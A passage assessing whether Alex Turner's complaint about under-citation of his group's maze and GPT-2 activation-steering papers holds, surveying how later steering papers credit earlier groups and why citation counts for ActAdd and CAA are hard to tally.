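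In the same comment, Turner complained that other researchers cited the maze and GPT-2 papers too little, given how much activation engineering had grown. He asked readers to cite both and supplied the references. He gave the ActAdd paper's original title, so he probably wrote this before October 2024.

The evidence closest in time supports him. *Steering*, a seminar page by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii from November 2024, traces activation steering through three papers, none of them by Turner's group or about CAA. One of the three, by Lucchetti and Guha, corrects a code model's mistakes with vectors computed from pairs of correctly and wrongly handled prompts, which is very close to CAA. But the page is weak evidence, since it was written for teaching and three papers were enough for that. It also presents Lucchetti and Guha's 2024 paper as the starting point and Li's 2023 method as a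 later step.

Research papers treat the GPT-2 work better.

| Source | Credit for steering |
|---|---|
| Postmus and Abreu | Li's and Turner's groups for activation engineering; Rimsky's for contrastive vectors |
| Wehner and colleagues | Turner's and Li's groups for "initial work" |
| *Steer2Edit* | Zou's, Turner's and Arditi's groups, among others |
| *Steering at the Source* | Subramani's group for activation steering; a 2024 source for activation addition |
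| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Subramani's and Turner's groups together |
| *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | Subramani's and Li's groups for the foundations; Zou's and Turner's for formalising them |
| *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* | Turner's, Zou's and Rimsky's groups |

These papers show that Turner's complaint no longer fits the GPT-2 paper well, at least among people who write about steering. He may have been right when he made it, since most of the papers appeared long afterward.

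Citations of the ActAdd and CAA papers would be hard to count because each paper is cited in more than one form. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) still lists the ActAdd paper under its first title, *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) uses the second, and researchers date it to 2023 or 2024. The first author of the CAA paper changed her name, and *A Geometric Account* cites both "Panickssery et al., 2023" and "Rimsky et al., 2024" in one list, apparently the preprint and the conference version of the same paper. An automatic count could easily split one paper's citations in two or count a single mention twice.

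Turner has a stronger case about the maze paper, which none of the accounts in the table credits. Citing only the GPT-2 work leaves out where the group first tried the technique. The omission is understandable, because these authors write about language models, and the maze work was not the first to steer one. Turner writes in his comment that he made his forecast in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors", but Subramani and colleagues had published theirs eight months earlier. His statement is defensible only if he meant vectors found by subtraction alone. The idea of steering a language model from inside is older still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Giulianelli and colleagues with first using a trained probe to do so in 2018.
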